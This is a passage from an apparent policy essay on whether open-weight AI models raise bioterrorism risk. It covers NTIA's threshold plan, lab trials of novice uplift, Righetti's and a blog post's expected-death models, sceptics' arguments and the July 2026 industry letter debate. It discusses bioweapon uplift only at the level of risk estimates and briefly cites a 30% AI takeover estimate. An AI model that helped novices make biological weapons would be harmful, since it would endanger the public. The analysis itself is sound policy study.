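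Under NTIA's plan, officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting access. NTIA worried that proof of danger might come only after a release. Its best answer was to recommend testing closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to reach similar abilities within months or years.

Testing closed models gives warning only for as long as open models lag behind them, though. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in 2026, but Active Site's laboratory trial took about eight months from its start in June 2025 to the publication of results in February 2026. A government that waited for a similar trial on a closed model would probably get the result after open models had caught up. Question tests are fast enough, but they don't reliably predict what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

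The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), one of two later reviews that covered more ground, dealt mainly with specialised biological tools. It concluded that these tools could design simple structures such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. That finding has little bearing on whether a chatbot helps a beginner with a known virus, the question addressed in most of the studies cited against open weights.

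The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by an international group of experts, noted that several developers had added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. According to the report, it is also hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold attackers back.

### From test scores to expected deaths

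A government that sets a threshold needs some idea of how many lives are at risk if a model crosses it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate this for one scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the report, as well as the disputed 2023 policy paper.

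Righetti first defined a worrying test result. In a randomised trial, the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza would have to be 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. AI would also have to help people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's rated satisfactory. None of RAND's 12 main teams had written such a plan.

To turn that result into deaths, Righetti multiplied a series of estimates:

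- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus
- what share would get past the police and other obstacles
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic (about 20%)
- how many people the epidemic would kill (about 2.5 million)

The group with science and engineering degrees has about 20 million people. Righetti estimated that about 1% of them could make such a virus without AI, and about 11% could if AI crossed the threshold, an increase of 2 million people. Righetti also assumed that the share of graduates who would try in a given year would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

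With these and similar changes for other groups, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Multiplying the central estimates does not give exactly these figures, because Righetti ran simulations that varied the inputs over wide ranges. Righetti valued the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, the level of damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. If AI also helped people discover dangerous new viruses, the total could reach 50,000 deaths a year.

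The 90% range for the 14,000 figure is about 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave a median of 8,000, which is close to the original figure. But they filled in Righetti's model after reading Righetti's case for it, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be.

Laboratory trials can measure only the second item on the list. Active Site's trial found no gain in the share of beginners who completed its core tasks, but the confidence interval extended to a gain of slightly more than 10 points, so the trial could not quite rule out a benefit of the size Righetti assumed. The tasks were also separate and harmless, which made them easier than the feat in Righetti's threshold. The share of people who would try is much harder to study because so few ever have. If Righetti's figures for that share are ten times too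 high, the estimate of deaths is also ten times too high.

Righetti assumed that nobody would add further safeguards. The estimates therefore fit open-weight models better than closed ones, whose developers can block requests.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, gives a much higher figure, specifically for open-weight models. It guesses that releasing open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such open models exist and closed ones have good safeguards.

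Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the author took to have killed about 30 million people. The author thought releasing the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would account for only 30,000 of the 100,000 deaths. The other 70,000 depend on what "somewhat more" means and on the possibility of a much worse pandemic. If every pandemic were like Covid-19, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year to reach 100,000 deaths.

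The table gives the expected deaths per year for different assumptions.

| Added chance of a pandemic per year | If it kills 2.5 million | If it kills 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | about 8,000 | about 100,000 |
| 0.9% | 22,500 | 270,000 |

Righetti's central estimates belong in the bottom left of the table, though the simulations gave a lower total of 12,000. The post's author thought an attack less likely than Righetti did but expected it to kill 12 times as many people. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how severe an epidemic would be, which studies of chatbots cannot determine.

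The author said that the figure depended heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and that publicity about a first attack might inspire others. One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists could already do great damage cheaply but rarely try. Experience won't settle the argument soon, because even if the added annual chance were 0.33%, about 299 years in 300 would pass without an extra pandemic.

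Despite this estimate, the author thought that people worried about AI taking control from humans should not campaign against releasing such models. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study how to keep advanced AI under control, and the author put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%. Even a 0.01 percentage point cut in the chance of an event that kills everyone would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

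The conclusion therefore also depends on a guess about how much open weights help safety research. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with small ones. If so, limiting only the largest models would preserve most of the benefit.

The author did not want to campaign for releases either, calling them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. The author thought developers should at least filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the danger to a half or a third. Much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it.

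The estimate is also out of date. Open-weight models have probably caught up with Claude Opus 4 in general ability since it was made, so a world without open-weight models that capable is no longer the right comparison for a new release.

### The sceptics and the cost of waiting

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with sponsorship from the US State Department, that the discussion paid too little attention to the history of biological weapons. They argued that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if such weapons were easy to make. Living organisms change and react to handling, they said, so anyone developing a weapon faces a long period of trial and error. They considered the skill to handle a pathogen a greater obstacle than obtaining one.

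They also described how the MIT classroom exercise reached governments. *Science* ran a news story on it, a series of reports followed, and by November 2023 the British prime minister was warning that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. This sequence suggests that a session with about a dozen participants could influence governments, though it doesn't prove that the exercise caused the warning.

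History is weaker evidence about attackers who have a chatbot than about those who had none, since a good adviser might shorten the trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues also wrote that much, if not all, of the information was available to anyone with above-average search skills. But beginners in the study by SecureBio and Scale AI learned almost nothing useful from the web, which suggests that the skill needed to search offers little protection when a chatbot can do the searching. The main argument made by Lentzos and colleagues, about hands-on skill, does fit the results of Active Site's trial.

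They still wanted a structured assessment of AI by governments, independent experts or a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

People who want to act sooner can accept most of this history, because their argument is about what happens if the sceptics are wrong. A developer can correct a mistaken delay by publishing the weights later, but cannot undo a mistaken release. Seger and colleagues reasoned this way when they called it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks.

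This is a strong argument for a short delay but a much weaker one for an indefinite ban. A three-month delay for testing gives up three months of benefits, while an indefinite ban gives up all of them and continues whatever the evidence shows, unless its supporters specify what result would end it. Similarly, if sceptics count a null result as reassurance, they should say what positive result would change their minds and how a government could get it before the weights were public.

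### The industry letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the argument in Washington was mostly about China. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

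The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Three days later it had 77, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). The newsletter article *Cui Bono* reported that OpenAI had joined within days and that the letter had more than 270 signatories within two weeks.

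The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They argued against prohibition because cybersecurity defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and because openness lets many researchers look for flaws in the models themselves. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

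They never mentioned biology, where their argument about defenders is much weaker. A company can use a model to find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker exploits them, but nobody can repair the human immune system that way.

Anthropic published Amodei's response on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer from cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wanted limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might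 cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that capable models might let people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited no trial showing that models could help people make such weapons quickly, and said testing should settle such questions.

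On paper, neither side wanted to prohibit open weights as a category. They disagreed about timing. The companies wanted to respond to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wanted to test for harms in advance. His proposal could still stop some releases. A developer whose closed model fails a biology test can add filters and try again, but that would not work for open weights. Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails.

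Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he meant using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. In June, Washington had pulled Anthropic's model Fable 5. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the company had then made the same argument as the letter.

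The sanctions that Axios described were a response to the alleged theft of American research, not to biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations. In a 2024 report, the US government's NTIA directly examined the biological case for restricting model weights and recommended against restrictions.
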